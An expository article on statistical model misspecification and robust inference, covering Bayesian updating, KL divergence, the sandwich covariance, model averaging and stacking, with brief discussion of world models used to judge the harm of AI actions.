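# Statistical model misspecification and robust inference

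## Models, beliefs and what it means for every candidate to be wrong

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, each a candidate account of how some data came about. The model is misspecified when the distribution that generated the data is not in the set. Nearly every model in practical use is misspecified, because real processes are more complicated than a workable formula can describe. Robust inference is a loose name for methods that try to draw usable conclusions despite misspecification. Statisticians have worked on the problem since at least the 1960s. In the 2020s it gained a new application in using a learned model of the world to judge whether an AI system's next action would do harm.

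### Bayes' rule with two coins

In Bayesian inference, a person holds degrees of belief in the candidates and revises them as data arrive. For example, a coin might come from a bag of fair coins and coins that land heads 80% of the time. The model is this pair of candidates, labeled by a parameter θ, which here is the chance of heads, either 0.5 or 0.8. The prior is the belief in each candidate before any toss, say 50% each. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability it gives to the observed data.

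Four tosses come up heads, heads, heads, tails. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, the biased coin with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales so that the results add up to one. With π(θ) for the prior and p(y | θ) for the likelihood of the data y,

$$\pi(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(\theta')\,p(y\mid\theta')}$$

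The result is the posterior: 0.62 for the biased coin and 0.38 for the fair one. (If θ can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum.)

The posterior predictive forecasts the next toss by averaging the candidates' forecasts with the posterior weights, so there is no need to choose a coin. Here it gives about a 69% chance of heads (0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5).

### When no candidate is right

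*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if the data came from the model's distribution at some parameter value θ*, and as misspecified if no such value exists. The bag model is misspecified if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, because both candidates are then wrong, even though no single toss would look strange. The definition does not distinguish degrees of error, so a slightly wrong model counts as misspecified just as a badly wrong one does.

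A model can be misspecified in many ways. It can have the average relationship right but the shape of the noise wrong, for instance by assuming bell-shaped measurement errors when large errors are far more common than a bell curve allows. It can also lack a variable. If a hospital models its daily admissions with a constant rate and doesn't account for the flu season, no value of that rate can reproduce both busy winters and quiet summers. Or the data can be contaminated, as when a scale occasionally records pounds as kilograms.

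Jewson declines to say whether that last one is a fault of the data or of the model, which is reasonable because a richer model with a component for bad readings could be correct for the same data. Misspecification can also be deliberate. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, points out that the ideal model often takes too long to compute, so people use a faster approximation, such as one that keeps only the dependence between pairs of variables.

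### Measuring the distance from the truth

Because "wrong" covers so many cases, the theory needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The usual measure starts from the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% heads scores 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 1.61 if it lands tails.

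Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, recount the classical argument for the log score. A scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs, and local, meaning that only the probability of the actual outcome counts. The log score is the only rule with both properties. It is also built into Bayes' rule. For independent observations, the log scores over a dataset add up to minus the log-likelihood, so the candidates that gain weight are exactly the ones with good log scores.

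The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average extra log score a forecaster pays for using a candidate f when the data come from g:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)=\mathbb{E}_g[-\log f(Y)]-\mathbb{E}_g[-\log g(Y)]=\int g(y)\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The subtracted term in the middle expression depends only on the truth, so it is the same for every candidate. A candidate that minimizes the expected log score therefore also minimizes the KL divergence. This is useful because we can estimate the expected log score by averaging over data, without knowing g.

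For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.020 to the fair candidate and 0.105 to the biased one. Both candidates are wrong, but the fair coin is closer by about 0.085 per toss.

Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, show that the posterior predictive has the smallest KL divergence from the true candidate, averaged over the posterior, of any possible forecast. The proof assumes that the posterior weights are the right ones to average with, and therefore that the truth is among the candidates.

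KL divergence is not symmetric. A candidate that gives zero probability to something that does happen is infinitely far from the truth, while one that spreads its probability evenly over twice the true range is only 0.69 away. KL divergence is also very sensitive to rare events. Under a bell curve with standard deviation 1, an observation one unit from the center adds a penalty of 1.4 and one ten units out adds 50.9, so a single stray reading can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Jewson and colleagues warn that the closest candidate can therefore accommodate the tails but describe the bulk of the data poorly.

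### Closed, complete and open problems

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted problems into three classes by how the true model relates to the list of candidates, which they called M. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) restates these classes. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, but the analyst does not know which one it is. In an M-complete problem, the analyst can conceive of a true model but cannot write it down or use it, and so works with surrogates. In an M-open problem, a true model exists but nobody can specify it at all.

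Le and Clarke prefer a stricter reading of M-open, in which no true model can be imagined. Clarke and Yao's examples fit this reading. They class the interactions of genes and chromosomal proteins as M-complete, because one can believe that an accurate model exists while leaving out most of the detail. Their M-open example is the works of Shakespeare, taken as a sequence of letters, because no analysis of them would enable anyone to produce a 155th sonnet.

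Under the strict reading, there is no g, so there is no KL divergence to minimize and nothing for the posterior to converge to. For this reason, *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024), which notes that the definitions are not entirely settled, adopts the M-complete assumption when it proves results about large samples. Many authors use only two classes, which is enough for the theorems about wrong models. For example, Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, call a problem M-closed if the true distribution is among the candidates and M-open if it is not.

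*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) identifies the main objection to averaging models outside the M-closed setting, which is that it is unclear what a prior means on models one knows to be false. Le and Clarke answer that the weight is a kind of pseudo-belief, the weight one would give to the action of predicting with the model. This justifies computing the weights, but a posterior weight of 0.99 on a model no longer means that the model is 99% likely to be true.

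### What a correct model guarantees

If the truth is among the candidates, Bayesian inference has strong guarantees. The oldest is Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem that, if the true parameter is drawn from the prior, the posterior will concentrate on it as independent observations accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) also presents the standard criticism that the theorem covers only a set of parameters with prior probability one, and the truth might lie outside that set. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on a single value satisfies the theorem, but the posterior stays at that value whatever the data.

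Lorraine Schwartz found a more useful condition in the 1960s. As Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) explain in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, the prior must put some weight on candidates arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence. The posterior then concentrates around the true distribution, but in principle it can still favor densities that oscillate ever faster around the true density without converging to it. For models with finitely many parameters, Bariletto and colleagues show that this failure requires oscillations tuned precisely to the truth, which a modeler would not introduce by accident.

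The other promise concerns intervals. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, while its coverage is how often, over repeated datasets, such an interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem connects the two. As Bochkina states it, if the model is correctly specified and standard smoothness conditions hold, then with enough data the posterior resembles a bell curve near the true value, and its variance matches the variance of its center across datasets. A 95% credible interval therefore has about 95% coverage.

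Unlike the two-coin bag, a model that allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1, all equally plausible at the start, includes the 60% coin. If that coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. With 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the interval narrows around the true value, running from 0.59 to 0.61.

When a model is misspecified, a narrower uncertainty band does not mean that the estimate is closer to the truth. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2026) fit a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 points from a sine curve plus noise with standard deviation 0.4. The model has the noise right but the shape of the curve wrong. As the data grow, the 95% band tightens around the straight line given by the pseudo-true parameter, the one whose distribution is nearest the truth in KL divergence. An analyst who doesn't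 know the true curve can still notice trouble, because the errors will be lopsided and too many observations will fall outside the predicted range.

### Why data repair a bad prior and not a bad likelihood

For independent observations, Bayes' rule in logarithms reads

$$\log\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n})=\log\pi(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid\theta)+\text{constant}$$

The posterior multiplies the prior by one likelihood factor per observation, so the prior matters less as data accumulate. In the earlier example of a bag with only two kinds of coin, if the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, each toss shifts the log-odds toward the fair candidate by 0.085 on average. Someone who starts out favoring the biased coin by 100 to 1 will typically reach even odds after about 55 tosses. Someone who starts at even odds and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses will favor the fair coin by roughly 4,700 to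 1. After a few hundred more tosses, the two will agree almost perfectly, and both will forecast 50% heads for a coin that gives 60%.

The disagreement between the priors therefore fades, but the shared error remains. Jewson makes the general point that, in models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, but more data generally does not correct a wrong likelihood. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives from Doob's theorem that two people with different priors will come to agree. Such agreement is not evidence enough that they have found the truth, because people who share a wrong model can agree just as firmly, as the coin example shows.

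Data do not always correct a poor prior. A candidate with prior weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the data, and one can think of misspecification as an extreme case of this mistake, in which the truth itself has weight zero. In models with infinitely many parameters, a prior that seems sensible can also keep the posterior from converging on the truth, and this can happen for a very large set of possible truths.

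### World models, and three things people mean by "robust"

A world model predicts the consequences of actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make it one component of a framework for proving AI systems safe. Without a world model, they argue, a safety check can only relate an AI system's inputs to its outputs, while harm usually depends on what happens in the world afterward. A world model can also be a posterior over many "theories", as in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), where each theory gives a probability of harm for an action in a given context. The paper's main results assume that the true theory is one of them. This assumption, called realizability, is the M-closed setting.

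An obvious way to use such a posterior is to average the predictions of its candidate explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, an AI system should estimate the overall probability of harm rather than arbitrarily commit to one explanation. If the risk is 30% under one explanation and zero under the other, the average is 15%. This estimate is better than ignoring the danger, but it is half the true risk if the explanation that predicts harm is correct.

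Errors that make an action look safer than it is are worse than their average size suggests. If a planner compares a hundred actions using risk estimates that are too high as often as they are too low, and picks the action with the lowest estimate, that action is disproportionately likely to be one whose risk the model has underestimated. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how optimization tends to favor actions with over-optimistic predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes a related distinction for safety filters, which block actions that look dangerous: a wrong world model can make a filter too cautious or, more dangerously, too confident in unsafe regions.

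People use the word "robust" for at least three different aims. In the classical sense, which Kelly and colleagues adopt, small departures from the assumed model should change the conclusions only a little. Resisting outliers is the standard example. Others want uncertainty intervals whose actual coverage matches their stated coverage. A method can change one of these properties without changing the other. For example, multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged but changes the spread of the posterior. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) accordingly treats them as separate problems. The third aim is a conservative model or bound, which does not understate the probability of harm, though it may overstate it. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something like this when they say a world model should, where feasible, overapproximate the effects relevant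 to safety.

A method can succeed at one aim and fail at another. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 independent trips and crashes on three of them. A method that resists outliers may discount the crashes as bad data, describe the typical trip very well, and put the crash risk near zero. A valid 95% interval for the crash rate would run from about 0.06% to 0.9%. A conservative planner would act on the upper end, or on a higher rate if street conditions might change. A planner that assumed every trip ends in a crash would never understate the danger, but it would never send the robot out.

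## Where a wrong model settles with unlimited data (1966 to 2013)

Between 1966 and 2013, statisticians worked out where a wrong model settles as data accumulate, how it gets there, and how far to trust its uncertainty intervals along the way. Under fairly mild conditions, it settles on the pseudo-true parameter, the value whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. For example, two people with different priors over the same two coin biases, both wrong, end up agreeing on the one closer to the truth. Depending on the question, the pseudo-true parameter can be exactly what the analyst wanted or badly misleading.

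### Why the closest candidate wins

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of θ₁ against θ₂ start at their prior value, and each independent observation y adds log p(y | θ₁) − log p(y | θ₂). By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches its expected value under the true distribution g, which is KL(g‖p_θ₂) − KL(g‖p_θ₁). If θ₁ is closer to the truth, the log-odds grow roughly linearly and the odds grow exponentially. The growth rate depends only on the gap between the two divergences, however large both are. A gap of 0.01 per observation multiplies the odds by about 22,000 after 1,000 observations.

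Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates, as data accumulate, on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the real distribution of the data. It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but can contain several points if the model is wrong. Berk gave an example in which the way the posterior divides its weight among these points never settles.

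*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives an example in which a posterior can put nearly all its weight near one of two equally good candidates by chance. The model contains normal distributions (bell curves) with variance 1 and a mean that is either at least 1 or at most −1, while the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0. The candidates with means 1 and −1 are equally close to the truth. The log-odds between them equal twice the sum of the observations, so they follow a random walk with no drift. After 10,000 observations, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 200, and in about 98% of datasets one candidate is favored over the other by more than 99 to 1. Chance determines which one is favored, and this changes whenever the running sum changes sign. Kleijn and van der Vaart rightly call the situation somewhat artificial.

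Two candidates can also tie because they differ only in the probabilities they assign to outcomes that never occur under the true distribution. Every observation then has the same likelihood under both, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds.

Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even when the model is wrong. Exponential families, which include the normal, Poisson and binomial models, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

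### Huber, White and the sandwich

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter value θ̂ that gives the observed data the highest likelihood. Peter Huber in 1967 and the econometrician Halbert White in 1982 analyzed how this estimate behaves when the model is wrong. It converges to the pseudo-true parameter, written θ* from here on, and across repeated datasets it scatters around θ* in a bell curve. The usual formula for the width of that bell curve assumes the model is correct.

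The right formula takes a few lines to derive. The score s(y, θ) is the derivative of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ. The scores of all the observations add up to zero at θ̂, because the likelihood peaks there. Expanding this sum around θ* gives

$$0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(y_i,\hat\theta)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(y_i,\theta^*)-nV(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad V=-\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p(Y\mid\theta^*)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^{\top}}\right]$$

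V measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around its peak at θ*. The score at θ* averages zero under g, again because θ* is a peak. Let Λ = E_g[s(Y, θ*) s(Y, θ*)ᵀ] be its variance. The sum of n independent scores then has variance nΛ, and solving for θ̂ − θ* gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}$$

This is the sandwich covariance, with Λ in the middle. It reduces to the usual formula, V⁻¹/n, when Λ = V, as is the case in a correct model. Every density in the model integrates to one, and differentiating that identity twice with respect to θ gives Λ = V, provided that the expectations use the model's own distribution at θ. If the data come from some other distribution, Λ and V may differ.

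An analyst can estimate both matrices by averaging over the data, without knowing g, which makes the sandwich practical. Economists now use it widely. But *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024) quotes a caution from White's own paper that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest." The sandwich gives a valid standard error for θ*, but θ* may not be the parameter the analyst wants to know.

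White also turned the equality into the information matrix test, which estimates Λ and V at θ̂ and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a variance fixed at 1, but the data have variance 4. The score is y − θ, so V = 1 and Λ = 4. With a few hundred observations, the test will almost certainly reject the model.

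Passing the test is much weaker evidence. The test performs poorly in small samples, and even with unlimited data it only checks whether two matrices are equal, which they can be when the model is wrong. Suppose the data come from a Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has much heavier tails than the normal. Under the same normal model, V and Λ are both 1. The model passes in the limit, and the standard error for the mean is right, although the shape of the distribution is wrong. If the model also had to estimate the variance, the test would involve fourth powers of the data and would detect the heavy tails. What the test can detect therefore depends on which parameters the model includes.

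### The posterior's width

Until the 2010s, Bayesian theory for misspecified models covered where the posterior converges and how its mean behaves, but largely omitted its shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) described that shape in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. Near its peak θ̂, the log-likelihood is approximately a constant minus (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂), and the prior is nearly flat over so small a region. The posterior is therefore approximately normal with mean θ̂ and covariance V⁻¹/n.

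The posterior's center is therefore as good an estimate as maximum likelihood gives, but its covariance, V⁻¹/n, omits Λ and so does not reflect how much the scores actually vary. The posterior mean and median still vary across datasets with the sandwich covariance, and a credible interval can be too narrow or too wide for that variation.

A normal model with its variance fixed at 1 gives credible intervals that are too narrow when the data have variance 4. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the mean is the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n, but the sample average has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side, and a normal variable stays within that range about 67% of the time. Coverage stays at this level at every sample size because the interval and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. With 100 observations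 they are ±0.196 and 0.2, and with 10,000 they are ±0.0196 and 0.02.

Kleijn and van der Vaart use this model with a general variance to show that the interval can be too narrow or too wide by any factor. If the true variance is 100, the interval covers about 16% of the time. If it is 0.25, the coverage is above 99.9%, and the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be.

Letting the model estimate the variance would fix this example, but the problem also arises in models whose variance isn't fixed. Suppose a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, is fitted to accident counts from many independent districts. If the real variance is three times the mean, the estimated accident rate will still converge to the right average, but its 95% interval will cover that average only about 74% of the time. A sandwich interval would cover it 95% of the time. Later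 work instead adjusts a learning rate to restore coverage, and Wu and Martin (2020) compare several ways to do this in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*.

### The conditions

The 2012 theorem on the posterior's shape, in its version for independent observations, requires roughly the following:

- All the observations come from the same distribution, and the model has a fixed, finite number of parameters.
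- Exactly one parameter value minimizes the KL divergence, the minimum is finite, and the value lies inside the allowed range, not on its edge.
- Near θ*, the log-likelihood changes smoothly with θ and is not too sensitive to extreme observations, and the KL divergence curves upward in every direction.
- The prior density is continuous and positive near θ*.
- With enough data, a statistical test can tell θ* apart from candidates a fixed distance away. This holds, for example, if the range of θ is closed and bounded and the densities vary continuously with θ.

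These conditions depend on the unknown truth as well as the model, so nobody can check all of them in advance. The edge condition is easy to violate. Suppose the true mean is 0.2 and we fit the earlier model, which excludes means between −1 and 1. The closest candidate is unique, with a mean of 1, but it is at the edge of what the model allows. The posterior there looks like a decaying exponential instead of a bell curve, and its width shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

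Models with infinitely many parameters, such as a prior over all smooth curves, need further conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) require the prior to put enough weight near the closest candidate, and they limit how complex the model can be. They also deal with the fact that the kind of bound used in the standard proofs can fail under misspecification. In a correct model, the expected likelihood ratio of any candidate to the truth is at most 1, but in a wrong model the expected ratio of a bad candidate to the best one can exceed 1.

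This happens even with the two coins. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% candidate's average log score is 0.085 per toss lower than the fair one's. But the ratio of its likelihood to the fair coin's is 1.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so the expected ratio is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12 per toss. Over many tosses, the expected ratio grows without bound because of very rare sequences with unusually many heads, while the typical ratio goes to zero. The proof avoids this problem by raising the ratio to a small power. At a power of one half, the expected value per toss is still 1.01, but at one quarter it is 0.993, so the product over many tosses goes to zero.

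With two coins, the law of large numbers still ensures that the data eventually favor the closer one. In a model with many bad candidates, some will fit any given dataset well by chance, and convergence may take a very long time. This problem does not arise in a convex model, which contains every mixture of its own members. In such a model, the closest candidate is unique if it exists, and the expected ratio never exceeds 1. The well-known experiments in which Bayesian updating fails to concentrate use models that are not convex.

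### Decisions with the wrong width

If the center of the posterior is right, an interval with the wrong coverage matters little for some decisions. Someone minimizing squared error will choose the center whatever the posterior's width. The width matters when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other.

In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, Müller (2013) proposed replacing the standard posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centered at θ̂ with the sandwich covariance. According to the summary by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, this can reduce the risk (the average loss over repeated datasets) in large samples. Müller also gave an algorithm for models with many additional parameters that maximum likelihood cannot reasonably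 estimate.

For example, suppose an engineer must set a safety level from 100 measurements, using a normal model with variance 1 when the data have variance 4. Each unit below the true mean causes 19 times as much loss as each unit above it, so the best choice is the 95th percentile of the posterior for the mean. Under the standard posterior, this is 0.16 above the sample average, and the level is too low in about 21% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. Under the sandwich posterior, it is 0.33 above the average, which restores the 5% rate and reduces the average loss by about a third.

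Müller's result is about losses that depend on θ*. Andrews and colleagues quote his warning that the pseudo-true parameter "must remain the object of interest" for such inference to make sense.

### Questions the pseudo-true parameter can answer

The pseudo-true value is often a sensible thing to estimate. In linear regression with an assumed normal error, if the true average relationship is a straight line, the pseudo-true line matches it even when the errors are not normal, provided they average zero at every value of the predictors and have finite variance. The 2006 paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart extends this to flexible curves. If the true curve is in the model and the errors average zero and have tails that are not too heavy, the posterior concentrates on the true curve, even though the model's full distribution for the data is wrong. If the true curve is not in the model, the posterior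 concentrates, under some further conditions, on the curve in the model with the smallest mean squared distance from it.

A model that assumes Laplace errors instead converges to the median, with no condition on the tails. Because a few commuting times are very long, the two models converge to different curves. Both models may be wrong about the errors, but each curve is still a correct answer to a reasonable question. Wu and Martin give a similar result for exponential families, such as the Poisson model of accidents, where the closest distribution has the same mean as the true one.

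The pseudo-true parameter is much less useful when the quantity of interest has a meaning outside the model. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity and, with unlimited data, one reads 2 and the other reads 6. A model in which both are accurate is wrong. The best compromise is 4 if the instruments are weighted equally and 3 if the first gets three times the weight of the second. The true value could be 2, or 6, or 10 if both instruments read low.

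Andrews and colleagues study problems of this kind in general, assuming unlimited data, and ask when a Bayesian would treat the compromise as the answer. Within the class of priors they consider, this happens only if the model's error is negligible under the prior. The Bayesian must also keep believing that the error is as small as the data permit, even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. The result fails under small changes to the prior. They conclude that pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases. That seems right for quantities like these, but it is no objection to using a regression to estimate an average.

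The paper proposes an interval around the pseudo-true value whose width is proportional to how badly the model fits. If the gap between the instruments' readings doubles, so does the width of the interval. The more obvious approach, fixing a limit on the total error in advance, can narrow the interval as the disagreement grows. If the squared errors of the two instruments may add up to at most 10, readings of 2 and 6 allow values from 3 to 5. Readings of 1.8 and 6.2 disagree more but allow only values from 3.6 to 4.4, because the disagreement accounts for most of the permitted error.

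### A danger that more data do not reveal

In safety analysis, the quantity of interest is often the probability of a rare extreme, and a wrong model can misestimate it badly even at the pseudo-true parameter. Suppose the load on a structure follows a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the structure fails if the load exceeds 4. The true probability of failure is ½exp(−4√2), or about 0.0017. An analyst fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The closest normal distribution in KL divergence has the same mean and variance as the truth, but it gives a failure probability of about 0.00003, which is too low by a factor of about 55.

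With more data, the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong failure probability. After a million observations, a 95% interval for the variance, using the sandwich formula, runs from about 0.996 to 1.004, which gives a failure probability between 0.000030 and 0.000033. The interval has the correct coverage for the variance, but the error in the failure probability does not come from the variance. The analyst could see the error in the raw data, since about 1,750 of the million loads would exceed 4, while the fitted model predicts 32. With 500 observations, however, there would typically be one such load or none.

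The closest normal distribution gets the tail badly wrong, even though KL divergence is sensitive to rare events, because a normal has only two parameters. Extreme loads raise the fitted variance, but ordinary loads lower it. A normal distribution with a variance of about 1.88 gives the correct probability of exceeding 4, and any ordinary prior on the variance gives some weight to values near that. But this distribution describes everyday loads worse, and its KL divergence is 0.081 higher per observation than the best normal's. The posterior therefore eliminates it, and after 1,000 observations the odds against it are typically around 10³⁵ to 1.

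The same normal distribution can also overstate risk. It puts the chance of a load above 1 at 16%, when the truth is 12%. Minimizing KL divergence weighs overestimates and underestimates by their effect on the average log score, regardless of the harm they would do. Getting the chance of failure wrong by a factor of 55 has very little effect on that average. If a forecaster had to predict only whether each load exceeds 4, this error would worsen the average log score by about 0.005 per observation.

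Adding the Laplace distribution to the list of candidates would quickly solve this particular problem. Its expected log-likelihood is 0.072 higher per observation than the best normal's, so after 1,000 loads the odds in its favor would typically be about 10³¹ to 1.

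## Averaging several wrong models (1994 to the present)

Adding the Laplace distribution to the list of load models works so well because it is the true distribution. More often, all the models an analyst lists are wrong. Since the 1990s, the standard Bayesian advice has been to keep all of them and average their forecasts. But the standard method usually ends up putting almost all the weight on one model, and when two models are about equally wrong, which one gets it can depend on chance.

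### How Bayesian model averaging works

The case for averaging is that analysts who pick one model and treat it as the truth ignore the chance that they picked badly. *Bayesian Model Averaging*, an early survey of the method, argues that this makes inferences overconfident and decisions riskier than people think. In 1999, Hansen wrote that Bayesian averaging was "attaining a kind of cult status."

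For models M₁ to M_K, the forecast of a new observation ỹ is

$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(M_k\mid y)\,p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k),\qquad p(M_k\mid y)\propto p(M_k)\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,\pi(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$$

The integral is the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the model's own prior. Suppose one model fixes a coin's chance of heads at 0.5, and another gives every chance from 0 to 1 equal prior density. The coin lands heads 60 times in 100. The second model's best value, 0.6, makes this result about 7.5 times as likely as a fair coin does. But most of its other values fit badly, so its marginal likelihood is slightly lower than the fair-coin model's. With equal prior weights, the fair-coin model gets 52% of the posterior weight and the flexible model 48%, and the averaged forecast for the next toss is about a 55% chance of heads.

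The weights therefore depend heavily on the priors inside the models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a normal prior with standard deviation 10. Widening the prior to 100 barely changes the model's estimates, since both priors are nearly flat over that range, but it divides the model's posterior weight by about ten.

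### Why the average turns into a selection

Model averaging gives the weight to the true model if it is among the candidates, and otherwise to the wrong model closest to the truth, with each model's distance measured at its pseudo-true parameter. The same rule applies to parameter values within a single model, where the closest value gets the weight.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argued that people were using the method to combine models, which it was never meant to do. The formula assumes that exactly one model generated all the data, and the weights express uncertainty about which one. Minka called this "soft model selection," and the weight concentrates on a single model as data accumulate.

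Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point is labeled "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is a poor classifier, but a majority vote of the three is always right. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging shifts its weight toward the circle that fits best, even if the error rates are as close as 20% and 19.99%, so its accuracy falls. Minka's remedy keeps Bayes' rule but puts the prior on combinations of circles, and the posterior then converges on the majority vote.

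### A fair coin and two biased models

Two models of a fair coin, one giving heads a 40% chance and the other 60%, are both at a KL divergence of 0.020 from the truth. Each head adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log-odds in favor of the 60% model, and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. After 10,000 tosses their standard deviation is 40.5, but log-odds of 4.6 are enough to put 99% of the weight on one model. With 5,006 heads and 4,994 tails, a surplus of only 12 heads, the odds in favor of the 60% model are 130 to 1.

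Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often one of the two wrong models gets over 99% of the weight. This happens in 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, 91.2% after 10,000, and more than 99% after a million.

The normal candidates with means 1 and −1 behaved in the same way, but the coin shows the analyst's loss more clearly. An equal average of the two coin models forecasts 50% heads, which is correct. An analyst who starts with equal weights therefore has a perfect forecast before the first toss, but after 10,000 tosses will usually forecast either 40% or 60%.

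Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If a 42% model replaces the 40% model, it is closer to the truth and will eventually get nearly all the weight. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the 60% model has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this error stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611. It happens only because the models err in opposite directions. When the choice is between 40% and 42%, which are both too low, the data favor 42% with little trouble.

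### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian programs that infer evolutionary trees from DNA sequences very often give a tree a posterior probability close to 100%. The first such analysis, of five great ape species and 739 DNA sites, gave 0.9999. Later studies, however, gave near-total support to conflicting trees, depending on the evolutionary model or on which species the researchers included.

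To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species whose lineages all split at the same moment, a "star tree." They compared the three trees that group the species into pairs, although the data contained no information favoring any of them. Some sites in the simulated DNA evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed one rate for all sites, so every candidate was wrong. One tree received over 99% of the weight in 8% of the simulated datasets with 1,000 sites and in 97% of those with 10 million.

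A second simulation made one of the three trees true, but only just, by giving it a very short internal branch. A wrong tree got more than 99% of the weight in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 sites, 16.6% with 10,000, 9.7% with 100,000, and none with a million. Increasing the number of sites from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore made strong support for a wrong tree more likely.

The weights cluster at 0 and 1 only if the models still make different predictions at their best-fitting parameters. In a simulation with three species, all the candidate trees converged to the same star tree as the amount of data increased. Their weights then varied at random from dataset to dataset. This is less serious, because the estimated branch lengths would show that the trees were practically identical.

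Adding the true model to the list, whether the star tree or the fair coin, would help, so a defender of Bayesian averaging could blame the user for leaving it out. But biologists may find the star tree's simultaneous split implausible, and Yang and Zhu note that including it makes the result depend very strongly on the prior. They also point out that three decades of work on richer evolutionary models have not removed the problem. That seems a good reason to want a method that does less badly when every model on the list is wrong.

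### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast predict held-out observations best. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. With the log score, the weights solve

$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1$$

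Here p(y_i | y₋ᵢ, M_k) is model k's forecast of observation i after fitting all the other observations, so a flexible model can't raise its score by memorizing the data. Bayesian averaging scores each model separately on all the data. Stacking combines the forecasts before taking the logarithm, so a model can gain weight by predicting well the cases that the others predict badly.

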